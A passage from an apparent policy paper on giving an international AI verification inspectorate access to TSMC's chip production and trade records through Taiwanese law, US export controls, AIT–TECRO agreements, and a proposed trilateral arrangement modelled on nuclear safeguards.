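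The number of finished chips also cannot be calculated from wafer totals alone. In an invented example, TSMC makes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and every finished chip needs two dies. If 70% of the dies work and packaging ruins 5% of the chips, the result is 199,500 chips. If only 60% of the dies work, it is 171,000. An inspectorate with only the wafer count would therefore also want yields and scrap records.

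Yields are commercially sensitive because competitors could learn a lot from them about a foundry's costs and how well its process works. With packaging records, the inspectorate might not need yields. Almost every frontier AI chip goes through advanced packaging once, so the number of packages that pass their final test is close to the number of chips. This count would include dies sent to Taiwan from abroad for packaging, such as the Nvidia Blackwell dies sent from TSMC's Arizona plant in 2025. TSMC outsources some of this work to firms such as ASE, so the inspectorate would need their records too.

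The next step is the server factory. Server makers' records connect chips to the buyers of finished servers, which some smugglers have been moving. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged eight people over Super Micro AI servers that went illegally to China, according to a public television report, 許's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026). Lin describes a separate American case in which servers worth $2.5 billion travelled through intermediaries in South-East Asia.

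Customs declarations cover everything that officially leaves Taiwan, and Taipei already publishes totals based on them. In May 2026 shipments to South-East Asia were 90.8% higher than a year earlier, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* (2026). A jump like that might make an inspector ask where the servers were going, but to find out the inspector would need the individual declarations, which smugglers can falsify. Chips installed in a Taiwanese data centre would not appear in export data. Export permits probably contain more about the buyer and the intended use, but exporters need them only for goods that Taiwan controls.

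None of these production and trade records shows what anyone does with a chip after delivery.

A sensible, fairly narrow first request would ask for the number of finished chips of each design and the company that received each batch, and then for the server makers' deliveries. Wafer, yield and scrap figures would mainly help inspectors check the chip count. The inspectorate would not need circuit layouts, process settings or prices, and leaving them out would avoid many legal problems.

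### What Taiwan's laws would allow

Taiwan's government can probably obtain many of these records for its own use. Article 24 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the trade authorities demand business documents from importers and exporters and send officials to inspect them. This covers TSMC, which is an exporter. But the Act is about administering trade, so it is unclear whether officials could use it to count chips for an international body, or to ask about chips that never left Taiwan. A new statute would settle both questions.

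TSMC's contracts are one obstacle to sending the records abroad. TSMC promises confidentiality to its customers, many of whom compete with one another, so it would normally need a customer's consent to reveal that customer's orders. Commercial contracts often allow disclosures that the law compels, so a binding order from Taiwan's government might protect TSMC where a request from the inspectorate would not. Consent may be fairly easy to obtain, because a few companies design most AI chips. If the United States joined the AI agreement, it could require American designers to consent or to report their orders themselves.

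Consent also matters under the Trade Secrets Act. Article 2 protects information used in production, sales or operations if it is not generally known in the field, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Yields and customers' orders would very likely qualify. Under Article 13-1, a person who discloses such a secret without authorisation, for unlawful gain or to harm its owner, can go to prison for up to five years. Article 13-2 raises the maximum to ten years if the person intends the secret to be used abroad or in mainland China.

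A company that releases its own figures commits no offence under these articles. TSMC could therefore authorise the release of its yields, and Nvidia could authorise the release of information about its designs. Article 9 separately forbids officials to disclose, without good reason, trade secrets they learn through their work. If a company refused consent, a cabinet order might not count as a good reason. A law that required declarations and named the inspectorate as a recipient would be much safer.

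The National Security Act sets heavier penalties for disclosing secrets about "national core key technologies". Article 3, as amended in 2022, bans the unauthorised disclosure of such secrets for the benefit of a foreign state, mainland China or organisations they control, and Article 8 punishes this with five to twelve years in prison. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, decides which technologies count. Its first list, from December 2023, included chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below and some types of advanced packaging, so it covers the methods TSMC uses for AI chips.

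Taiwan's courts have punished the theft of chip secrets severely. IntelliNews reports that in April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer from the chipmaking equipment company Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for industrial espionage against TSMC.

A count of finished chips reveals little about how TSMC makes them, so it probably falls outside the National Security Act. Detailed yields are harder to classify, because an expert could use them to judge a process. TSMC's consent would help here too, since the offence concerns unauthorised disclosure. But if the inspectorate's staff included Chinese officials, TSMC would be unwise to rely on its own reading of the law and would want written confirmation from the Executive Yuan that the records contained no protected technology. The Executive Yuan could give this confirmation under the existing Act, though it might not bind a court.

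The export-control rules are less of an obstacle. Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act requires permission to export strategic high-tech goods, and a table of production figures is not one of them. Technical data might need a permit, but the economics ministry could settle that with an executive notice.

Article 12 of the Customs Act separately protects the government's own export records. It requires customs officials to keep declarations confidential, with exceptions that include agencies and persons approved by the Ministry of Finance. The ministry could therefore approve a transfer to another Taiwanese agency without new legislation, but it is less certain whether it could approve one to a foreign inspectorate.

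If Taipei made a binding international promise to supply the data, it would have to follow the Conclusion of Treaties Act of 2015. Under that Act, an agreement generally needs the legislature's approval if it affects people's rights and duties, concerns important national interests or requires changes to domestic law. A promise to make companies submit production records would almost certainly meet that test. The executive has more freedom with agreements that stay within existing law, and it could send a voluntary report, like the one on Resolution 1540, without concluding an agreement.

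### The American request for chip data in 2021

In 2021 the United States asked the chip industry for some of the same information. A worldwide shortage had forced carmakers to halt production, and the Commerce Department wanted to know where the bottlenecks were. On 24 September it published a questionnaire for companies throughout the supply chain, with a deadline of 8 November.

The questionnaire asked manufacturers what types of chip they made, how many they sold, how long customers had to wait and how much stock they held. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also asked for the top three customers and each one's estimated share of sales. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she might use compulsory measures if companies did not cooperate.

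Critics in Taiwan feared that answering the questions about customers would weaken TSMC's bargaining position and might help American competitors such as Intel. Taiwan's economics ministry said it would help companies that faced unreasonable demands. In early October TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, assured the public that the company would not give away its customers' confidential information.

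TSMC replied before the deadline, submitting a version for publication and further material for the department's confidential use. The company said it had disclosed no data about specific customers, which means it withheld what the department had asked for about its largest buyers. Raimondo did not carry out her threat.

The department still got much of what it needed, because information about the industry as a whole was enough to diagnose a shortage. In January 2022 it published findings from more than 150 responses, including that buyers' typical stocks of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

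An AI inspectorate would be in a harder position than the American government, because it would need to know who received the chips, which is close to what TSMC refused to reveal, and would lack Washington's power over TSMC's suppliers and customers. The episode suggests that a voluntary request could produce useful totals, but that TSMC would need customers' consent or a legal order to release names. Taipei neither ordered TSMC to answer in 2021 nor forbade it, so the episode does not show how the company would respond to a legal order.

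### How American export rules reach TSMC's records

Washington has since gained more access through its export controls. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC depends on American equipment, so the rule can cover a chip that never enters the United States. Lin describes how Washington used the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC and later extended it to slow China's AI development.

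In January 2025 the Commerce Department added reporting duties for foundries. Its due diligence rule presumes that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or below is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer has a trusted status or a trusted company confirms that the finished chip is below a set size. Foundries must send the department vetting information and regular reports about some of the designers they treat as trusted but the US government has not individually approved. American officials can therefore receive information about named customers, the kind of information TSMC withheld in 2021.

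However, these reports are a poor substitute for a production count. The reporting duty was aimed at companies that were not on the rule's original list of approved designers. That list included Nvidia and AMD, so the reports would miss many of the most powerful chips.

A further draft rule, which appeared in November 2026, would require manufacturers to get a licence before exporting certain chips whose designers are in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or some other countries, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were assessing its effect on their supply chains. Gigabyte, another server maker, does 20% to 25% of its server business in South-East Asia and had already held back some orders for the region while it waited for licences. Each licence application would give the US government another record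 of who wanted which hardware.

Trade policy may produce more data. Under an investment deal that AIT and TECRO signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in the United States get partial relief from future American tariffs on semiconductors. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a company may import up to 2.5 times its planned new American capacity free of these duties during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity afterwards. To apply the limits, American officials will presumably have to track each company's chip imports and the capacity of its plants. Their data would not cover chips shipped from Taiwan to other countries.

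Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the US government from publishing licence applications and related information unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. A confidential transfer to an inspectorate would not be publication, but the United States would still need a clear legal basis for it. The inspectorate would also rely on figures chosen and supplied by one of the states it was meant to check.

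### The export-control terms of the 2026 trade agreement

On 12 February 2026, AIT and TECRO signed a broader trade deal, the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Like the 2014 nuclear agreement, it sets out duties for Taiwan's ministries without calling Taiwan a state. Instead, it uses Taiwan's WTO name for the territory that TECRO represents.

Article 5.2 contains most of the commitments on chips, and they bind Taipei. It must align its export controls with American ones, particularly the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and adopt further measures to keep advanced semiconductors and computing equipment from reaching "covered nations". American law defines these as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Taipei must also be able to punish violations under administrative and criminal law, and extend its controls to "intangible technologies". It must consult Washington regularly about restricting Taiwanese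 dealings with people and companies on American blacklists.

Lin argues that this replaces an arrangement that relied too heavily on TSMC's own compliance with American rules. Both governments now share responsibility for enforcement. The change would be an improvement for an AI inspectorate, because Taiwan's government would have to build the permit files and investigative powers that a system of declarations also needs.

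The agreement does not, however, require TSMC to send its production records to Washington. The closest provision, Article 5.4, reaffirms existing rights and duties on customs cooperation, the exchange of confidential information and compliance visits under an earlier agreement between AIT and TECRO, which took effect in December 2024. Taipei therefore already accepts confidential exchanges and visits in customs matters. But Article 5.4 mentions no third party, so an inspectorate could not claim access under it.

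Two other clauses might be obstacles. One is Article 5.2(9), which bars Taipei from arrangements involving "science and technology cooperation with authorities of countries of concern", especially on AI. Verification is not obviously scientific cooperation, but someone in Washington or Taipei could argue that the clause applied if Chinese experts worked for the inspectorate and examined Taiwanese chip data. The agreement's definitions article does not define "countries of concern". AIT and TECRO could avoid a dispute by agreeing in writing that verification is exempt.

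Article 4.4 protects American companies from having to hand over technology, production processes, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business in Taiwan. Taiwan might breach it by requiring Nvidia to disclose its circuit designs before TSMC could manufacture the chips. The article allows regulators to obtain source code for a specific investigation, with protection against leaks, but has no comparable exception for chip designs. This is another reason to request chip counts rather than designs.

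A separate clause about China seems to pose less risk. AIT may end the agreement and restore tariffs if Taipei makes a new bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement with a covered nation. Lin concludes from the word "bilateral" that Washington did not mean to stop Taiwan from joining multilateral arrangements that include China. A multilateral AI agreement should therefore not trigger this clause, particularly since it would not be a trade preference.

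The agreement takes effect only after each side has told the other that its domestic procedures are complete, and either side can withdraw with six months' notice. In March, Lin reported that it still needed approval from Taiwan's legislature. Taiwanese officials have nonetheless been using its commitments to justify new export controls.

### Taiwan's controls on AI chip sales to China

In June 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission broke American rules but was not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese authorities could warn a seller about American law, but they could prosecute only for another offence, such as forging documents. IntelliNews reports that Taiwanese authorities made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers in May, on charges of falsifying paperwork.

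The gap was in the Foreign Trade Act. China was already on the list of restricted destinations under Article 13, but the restriction covered only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment and not the chips themselves, as 許 explains. Taiwan also had a separate blacklist of foreign organisations and individuals. By June it contained more than 11,480 names, drawn mainly from the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to a government release, 中央社訊息平台's *國際貿易署更新戰略性高科技貨品出口實體管理名單 新增納管265個涉武擴活動實體*. Huawei was on the blacklist, but a Chinese buyer that was not listed could still obtain AI chips without breaking this part of Taiwanese law.

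The economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in June that his ministry had begun work on legal changes, which it first had to agree with the national security, science and finance authorities (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026)). In October he confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, and that sending them to China would then be a crime. He gave no starting date (自由時報, *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026)). The controls might apply to every customer in China, not only blacklisted ones. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

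Legislators held a hearing on 2 November about whether this required a new law. One proposal would add an Article 13-2 to the Foreign Trade Act that specifies chips and chipmaking materials, raises penalties, and bars shipping goods through third countries. Lin, who also spoke at the hearing, thought the ministry could achieve much the same under its existing powers by publishing a longer list of controlled goods for China. Other scholars agreed that this would be more flexible. His argument seems strong for the list, since Article 13 already has the ministry maintain one, but higher penalties would need the legislature.

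Two days later, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry planned to align its rules with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. But on 7 December, *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the wider controls were still under review and that Taipei was also helping the United States investigate possible illegal shipments through third countries.

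If the new controls take effect, they should make Taiwan's export records much more useful. The International Trade Administration would have a file on each permit application for an AI server or advanced chip, and prosecutors would have a direct reason to investigate missing permits. Permits still would not cover chips used within Taiwan, and how useful they were for tracking exports to other countries would depend on how widely the ministry applied the licensing requirement. Permit records would therefore supplement TSMC's production count but could not replace it.

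### Production outside Taiwan

About 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips are made in Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The remaining 10% or so includes chips from TSMC's foreign plants and from other companies, such as Samsung and Intel, so TSMC's advanced production abroad is probably less than a tenth of the world total. This is an inference from a rounded figure, not a company statistic.

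Nearly all of that foreign production is in Arizona, where one of TSMC's six planned fabs was operating in May 2026, reportedly with high yields. The company's plants in Japan and China make older types of chip. Arizona's share will grow as TSMC builds more fabs there. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below.

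Taiwan's government could ask TSMC's headquarters for figures from the whole group, but it has no authority to send inspectors into a plant in Arizona. The American government has that authority, and it could compel the plant to hand over its production records. The Japanese and Chinese governments have the same power over TSMC's plants in their countries. An inspectorate would therefore need declarations from several governments even if it dealt with only one company.

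The inspectorate would also have to avoid counting chips twice. If TSMC makes dies in Arizona and packages them in Taiwan, the United States could declare the dies and Taipei could declare the finished chips. The inspectorate would need records of shipments between the two plants to see that both declarations described the same hardware.

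## Choosing the legal form of a channel for AI chip data

Even if an inspectorate knew exactly which chip records it wanted, it would still need someone in Taiwan to promise to supply them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one published proposal that covers how this could be arranged. It is a complete draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The agreement's members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for near-leading models in 2025. They would also move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000) into monitored facilities, and track new chips from the fab until they reached such a facility.

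### Taiwan in the 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues discuss Taiwan in their commentary on Article III, which sets up the agreement's governing bodies. They suggest that governments could work out something similar to the trilateral nuclear agreement. They also suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the main agreement's principles and open to inspection, including challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A three-party agreement and a declaration are legally very different, and the commentary doesn't include draft text for either.

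Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, so its later assurances confirmed a promise it had already made. The paper incorrectly describes Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. In an AI agreement, Taiwan would have no earlier ratification to confirm, so a declaration would have to create its legal obligations by itself.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could add others. A technical body would do the work of an AI inspectorate. The council would appoint that body's director-general, set the budget and approve challenge inspections. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and either the United States or China could veto a decision by the technical body.

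These rules would let China stop the council from approving any arrangement with Taiwan, a power Beijing did not have in 1971, when the IAEA's Board approved the trilateral agreement while Taipei still held China's seat. Once China had agreed to an arrangement, the consensus rule would help to keep it in place, because cancelling it would presumably require a new decision, which the United States could block. The bigger danger is that China could block every visit to Hsinchu, without attacking the arrangement itself, if the technical body had to approve each visit separately. The council should therefore approve the inspection schedule and the arrangement together, so that routine visits need no further decision.

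Taiwan's status would also affect TSMC's supplies. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement or to companies there. If Taiwan counted as outside, the Netherlands could hardly let ASML sell TSMC a lithography machine, and Nvidia might be unable to send dies from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan counted as part of China, chip shipments would normally go ahead, but every new machine would need the council's consensus, and Taipei would reject being classed as part of China. Article VI would also require a halt to AI chip production at any plant the technical body could not track. Without a channel to Taiwan, that would include most of the world's production, at plants that no member government controls.

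The rules on challenge inspections raise a similar difficulty. The "nation" where the site lies must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and inspectors may make at most 20 such visits a year to any member's territory. Beijing would say that it is the nation that must admit them, and might count visits to Taiwan towards China's limit of 20.

Article XII is more alarming for Taipei because it would let members use force, as a last resort, against a state or other actor trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including its rules on chip production. Members could not use this as a pretext for taking territory, but Taipei would still want a firm guarantee that a dispute over missing chips at TSMC could not be used to justify an attack.

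No other published proposal appears to explain how Taiwan would take part. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals only for technical feasibility and deliberately set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that inspectors work directly with chip manufacturers such as TSMC. That would avoid the question of Taiwan's status but would still require permission from Taiwan's government.

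### Six possible forms

The table compares six legal forms the channel could take. It assumes that states have already founded the inspectorate by treaty, and that both the United States and China belong to it.

| Form | Who has legal duties | Direct access for inspectors | Who could edit or withhold data | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party agreement with the United States | The inspectorate, Taipei and Washington | Yes | Taipei, though inspections and American records could expose it | Notice from a party |
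| Membership as a non-state entity | Taiwan and the other members, towards one another | Yes, on the same terms as for other members | Taipei, subject to inspection | Taiwan's withdrawal or a change to the founding treaty |
| Declaration and exchange of letters | Taipei, though lawyers could dispute how firmly | As far as the letters allow | Taipei | A further letter from either side |
| Contract with TSMC | TSMC and the inspectorate | TSMC's own sites, if the local government agrees | TSMC, or Taipei by ordering it to | Expiry, breach or a government order |
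| Transmission by Washington | Washington towards the inspectorate, and Taipei towards Washington if they agree on it | None | Taipei, then Washington | A decision by either government to stop |
| Submission through Beijing | Beijing | None without Taipei's separate consent | Taipei, then Beijing | A refusal by either government |

A three-party agreement would create a binding duty and provide access, without requiring the inspectorate to admit Taiwan as a member. It could also specify whose inspectors would visit. According to treaty data from Uppsala University (2026), the parties inspect each other in 95% of bilateral treaties, whereas 47.4% of multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution. An agreement that began between Washington and Beijing might therefore rely on American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues' draft would have both governments' inspectors approve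 medium-sized training runs on site. Taipei would be very unlikely to admit Chinese government inspectors to a TSMC fab, so the Taiwan arrangement would have to use the inspectorate's own staff, even if inspections elsewhere did not.

Membership would be neater, because Taiwan would have the same duties as other members and a right to see their declarations. The founders could allow it by copying the WTO's "customs territory" category or the tuna commission's "fishing entity" category. But they would have to write this into the treaty at the start, because a later amendment would need the council's consensus under the 2025 draft.

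Even the United States has not always offered Taiwan full membership of its projects. When it set up Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, Taiwan became only a "guest contributor", like the European Union and Canada, according to *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* by Chen, Wu and Gorin.

A declaration would be the quickest option, because Taipei could issue one without anyone's consent. In its 1974 judgments on French nuclear tests, the International Court of Justice held that a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to be bound. Whether that rule covers Taiwan depends on whether Taiwan counts as a state, which is the question everyone is trying to avoid. Letters between the IAEA and Taiwan's regulator extended inspectors' access in 1998, but those inspectors already had access and immunity under the trilateral agreement. An AI inspector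 relying on a letter alone would have only the protection that Taiwan's own law gave.

Letters might still be enough for a trial period. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path towards their agreement, in which further countries start by disclosing information voluntarily. Taipei could supply quarterly chip totals at that stage and negotiate a firmer arrangement later.

One advantage of a contract with TSMC is that it could cover the company's plants in Arizona and Japan as well as those in Taiwan, if the local governments agreed. The inspectorate would need separate contracts with ASE to cover its packaging lines and with Foxconn to cover its server factories. A company also cannot grant an inspector immunity or a visa. If TSMC broke the contract by withholding figures, the inspectorate might win damages, but these would not replace the missing figures.

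The United States could pass on Taiwanese data with less negotiation. Under the 2025 draft, the technical body would rely heavily on information that member states had gathered, and the United States could include Taiwan's figures in its contribution. Taiwan would probably have to agree. Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule", under which a government may not pass on shared intelligence without the source's permission, and Taiwan could insist on similar terms. The greater weakness is that inspectors could not check the figures, so China would have to trust the United States about how many chips American companies had bought.

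Taipei might like this form because Washington could remove whatever Taipei considered too sensitive before sending the data to the technical body. China would distrust the form for the same reason. The draft obliges the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, without filtering, so anything Taipei sent to it directly would reach Beijing.

Submission through Beijing would be the least useful form. China cannot make TSMC hand over its records, so China would be in breach as soon as it missed the first deadline. Taipei is no more likely to report through Beijing on chips than on chemicals, and inspectors would still need Taipei's permission to enter a fab.

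Of the six forms, only a three-party agreement and membership would both place a clear duty on Taipei and give the inspectorate a right of entry. The three-party agreement is safer to plan for because negotiators could add it after the inspectorate was set up. Contracts with TSMC could supplement the agreement by covering the company's foreign plants.

### What the United States could hand over

In 1971 the United States could hand over inspection rights that it already held as Taiwan's nuclear supplier. It has no general right to inspect TSMC's fabs, so it has no comparable rights to hand over to an AI inspectorate.

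Its closest equivalent comes from TSMC's use of American chipmaking tools. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers much of TSMC's production, but it controls who may receive a chip and does not entitle American officials to enter TSMC's buildings in Hsinchu. If TSMC refused them entry, the United States could threaten to cut off equipment or impose penalties, but it could not enforce a right of entry that TSMC or Taiwan had never agreed to.

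The United States also has leverage through American chip designers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and the United States can regulate Nvidia directly. It could order American designers to report how many chips they received from TSMC and to add a clause allowing inspections to their foundry contracts. These orders would cover most AI chips but would miss those designed elsewhere, including cases of particular interest to an inspectorate, such as the Sophgo dies that ended up in a Huawei processor.

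The United States also has ample economic leverage. Under the January 2026 investment deal, Taiwanese technology companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion in American production, and Washington lowered its general tariff on Taiwan from 20% to 15%, according to Fortune's *U.S., Taiwan reach a chippy new trade agreement* (2026). Washington could use this leverage to persuade Taipei to sign an inspection agreement, but the leverage cannot replace the agreement. American tools and designs give Washington a good reason to be a party to the arrangement and would help it obtain information, but they do not provide the inspection right that made the 1971 transfer possible.

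AIT and TECRO could create that right in a new agreement. They have agreed on checks of sensitive cargo before. The American Institute in Taiwan's *AIT-TECRO Agreements* lists two such agreements from 2006, a memorandum on trafficking in nuclear and radioactive materials and a declaration of principles on container security. A chip agreement would go much further, because it would let officials count goods inside a private company's plants.

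The two sides could also use a legal fiction from their 2014 nuclear agreement, which covers all nuclear material in Taiwan "as though" the United States had supplied it. They could treat every AI chip made in Taiwan as a product of American technology, which would be close to the truth for most chips.

Alternatively, supplier countries could attach inspection rights to the machines they sell. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, argues that governments should allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification system. A government could require any fab that buys a new machine from an American supplier to admit inspectors. Coverage would grow as TSMC replaced its equipment, much as American fuel brought foreign reactors onto the IAEA's list. The Netherlands would have to cooperate, since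 ASML is Dutch. ASML's machines could count as American for this purpose, as Australian and Canadian uranium did for Taiwan's reactors.

Two other differences from the nuclear case would remain whatever AIT and TECRO agreed. A fuel rod stays at its power station for years, but a finished AI chip may leave Taiwan within days. The nuclear inventory mainly lists items in Taiwan, whereas a chip inventory would have to record every chip that enters or leaves.

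Washington's interests would also differ from those it had in the nuclear case. It wanted to know about any plutonium that Taipei was hiding, so a joint report from the two governments was good evidence. With AI chips, American companies are among TSMC's main buyers. If the United States wanted to conceal a data centre, it might prefer that some shipments went unreported, and Taipei might find it hard to object. A notice signed by both governments would still catch ordinary errors and smuggling, but China could not treat it as proof that every shipment had been reported.

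### An arrangement in outline

The proposal outlined below adapts the nuclear agreements to chips. It assumes that AIT and TECRO have already signed a bilateral agreement giving American officials a right to inspect AI chip production in Taiwan.

1. **Signatories.** The inspectorate's director-general, AIT and TECRO sign. Taiwan's economics ministry and the US Commerce Department carry out the duties of TECRO and AIT.
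2. **Name.** The text refers to "the authorities represented by TECRO" and uses Taiwan's WTO name for the territory. It states that nothing in it affects any government's position on Taiwan's status.
3. **Items covered.** The inventory lists every plant in Taiwan that fabricates, packages or tests AI chips or builds them into servers, and every AI chip in those plants, whoever designed it. A chip leaves the inventory when the inspectorate confirms its arrival at a monitored facility, or its destruction.
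4. **Trade.** Members of the AI agreement apply its trade rules to the listed plants as if they were in a member state.
5. **Notification.** TECRO reports finished chips every month. AIT and TECRO jointly report each shipment to the United States within two weeks of its arrival. For other destinations, TECRO reports the departure and the receiving government separately reports the arrival.
6. **Access.** Only the inspectorate's own staff carry out inspections, on a schedule that the council approves with the arrangement. Taiwan's authorities give them immunity for their official acts.
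7. **Fallback.** AIT suspends its inspection rights for as long as the inspectorate is able to work. If inspections stop for 30 days, those rights return, and an outside auditor that the parties have already chosen also begins to count chips.
8. **Disputes.** Disagreements over missing chips go to arbitration, and members may not use force over them.
9. **Notice.** Any party may leave with twelve months' notice. If AIT leaves, the arrangement continues between TECRO and the inspectorate.
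10. **Surviving duties.** The parties go on tracking chips made before the end date, and chips from wafers already in production on that date, for six years. Confidentiality and the inspectors' immunity for past acts have no time limit.

TECRO would sign because Taipei, which signed as the Republic of China in 1971, could no longer do so under that name. The 2026 trade agreement has a useful way of extending TECRO's duties to other parts of the government. AIT and TECRO each name a "Designated Representative", and the term also covers any other authority with power over the matter. The same wording would cover Taiwan's customs service and the administration of the Hsinchu science park without a list of agencies that might go out of date.

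The disclaimer about status would help members that worry about recognising Taiwan by accident. According to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *What Do Trade Agreements Say About Taiwan?*, scholarly work and court cases suggest that concluding a treaty can amount to implied recognition, though lawyers disagree about whether a modern trade agreement counts. Recognition is a political act by one state towards another. Under this outline, members would not sign anything with Taipei, and the explicit disclaimer would make it harder to interpret their support for the arrangement as an intention to recognise Taiwan.

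The list of fabs should be short. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Packaging, testing and server assembly would add more sites. Scher and Thiergart describe tracking as an initial count of chips followed by continuous monitoring. The initial count would take some effort, because TECRO would have to prepare it from company records and inspectors would have to check it. By contrast, the IAEA had its initial count ready in 1971, because Section 9 of the trilateral agreement carried over the items already under safeguards from 1964.

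Under the 2025 draft, members would have to announce each planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, and the technical body would have to approve it first. If this applied to Taiwan, either council member could use its veto to hold up TSMC's deliveries. Reporting transfers only after arrival would avoid that risk, but chips could disappear on the way before anyone noticed. A reasonable compromise would be for TECRO to send a shipping schedule in advance, with no approval needed for individual deliveries.

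For shipments to other destinations, each side would report separately, so Taipei and Beijing would not have to sign the same document. If TSMC lawfully shipped chips to Shanghai, TECRO would report that they had left, China would report that they had arrived, and the inspectorate would compare the two reports.

The outline should also protect Taipei from rule changes it had no say in. Under the trilateral agreement, when the IAEA's Board changes its general safeguards rules, the parties amend the agreement to match only if the two governments ask for it. The 2025 draft would allow much faster changes. For example, the director-general could urgently lower the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, and the change would last 30 days without the council's approval. Such speed may be sensible for data centres, since AI changes quickly. For Taiwan, a new type of chip could join the inventory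 automatically if it met an agreed technical definition, but any new power for inspectors should need TECRO's consent.

The return of American inspectors would not be enough as a fallback. It was enough in the nuclear case because other countries broadly shared Washington's wish to stop a Taiwanese bomb, but China would have little reason to believe a count of TSMC's chips made by American officials alone. An outside auditor acceptable to both governments could keep a continuous record until the inspectorate returned. The auditor would need access under Taiwan's law from the first day of the arrangement, because the parties might be unable to agree on anything once inspections had stopped.

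The six-year limit on tracking reflects how quickly AI chips age. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands of years and the trilateral agreement sets no fixed time limit for it. Wafers in production need their own clause because a fab takes months to process one. Without it, TSMC could start a large batch before the end date and finish it afterward, leaving those chips uncounted.

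### If Washington gave notice

Suppose AIT gave notice on 1 January 2030. If the drafters had copied the nuclear clause, the arrangement would end six months later, on 1 July, even if Taipei and the inspectorate both wanted to continue. The inspectors would lose their right of entry that day. The American inspection rights under the bilateral agreement would return, because Washington had suspended them only while the inspectorate was at work. American officials could then count TSMC's chips and the inspectorate could not, so Washington would gain from leaving and Beijing would have a strong reason to follow.

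Under the outline, the notice would instead run until 1 January 2031, and the three parties could use the year to agree on a closing count. TECRO and the inspectorate would then remain bound to each other without AIT. The IAEA has worked this way before, under an agreement on the Taiwan Research Reactor to which Taipei is the only other party. AIT's inspection rights would stay suspended as long as the inspectorate kept working. Washington could also end the bilateral agreement, but it would then have no inspection rights to recover.

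The inspectorate would lose the joint reports on shipments to the United States. The damage would be limited if the United States remained a member of the wider AI agreement, because it would still have to declare chips arriving on its territory, and inspectors could compare those declarations with TECRO's figures. Washington might also press Taipei or TSMC to stop cooperating, perhaps through tariffs or equipment licences, and no clause in the arrangement could prevent that.

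A complete American withdrawal from the AI agreement would be much more serious. Under the 2025 draft, if nobody else had joined the council, China would be its only member and could presumably reach a consensus alone. Taiwan would then be sending TSMC's records to a body that China controlled. The arrangement should therefore let TECRO suspend its duties on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

It should also exempt Taiwan from the draft's rule that a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. Applied to Taiwan, this rule would close the most important part of TSMC, and Taipei would not sign an arrangement under which a decision in Washington could lead to that.

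The exemption would put the other members at risk, since most of the world's advanced chip production could continue without inspection. They could ask Taipei to promise that TSMC would not supply countries outside the agreement. But the United States would now be one of those countries, and Taipei is unlikely to stop supplying chips to the country it relies on for its defence.

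## Checking the records and protecting secrets

If the inspectorate, AIT and TECRO signed an arrangement like the one outlined above, TECRO would begin by reporting what Taiwan already has. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement gives members 120 days to submit a register of their chip clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and requires an update at least every 90 days. Taiwan's plants could follow the same timetable, but their register would need to contain different information.

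### From the first declaration to routine visits

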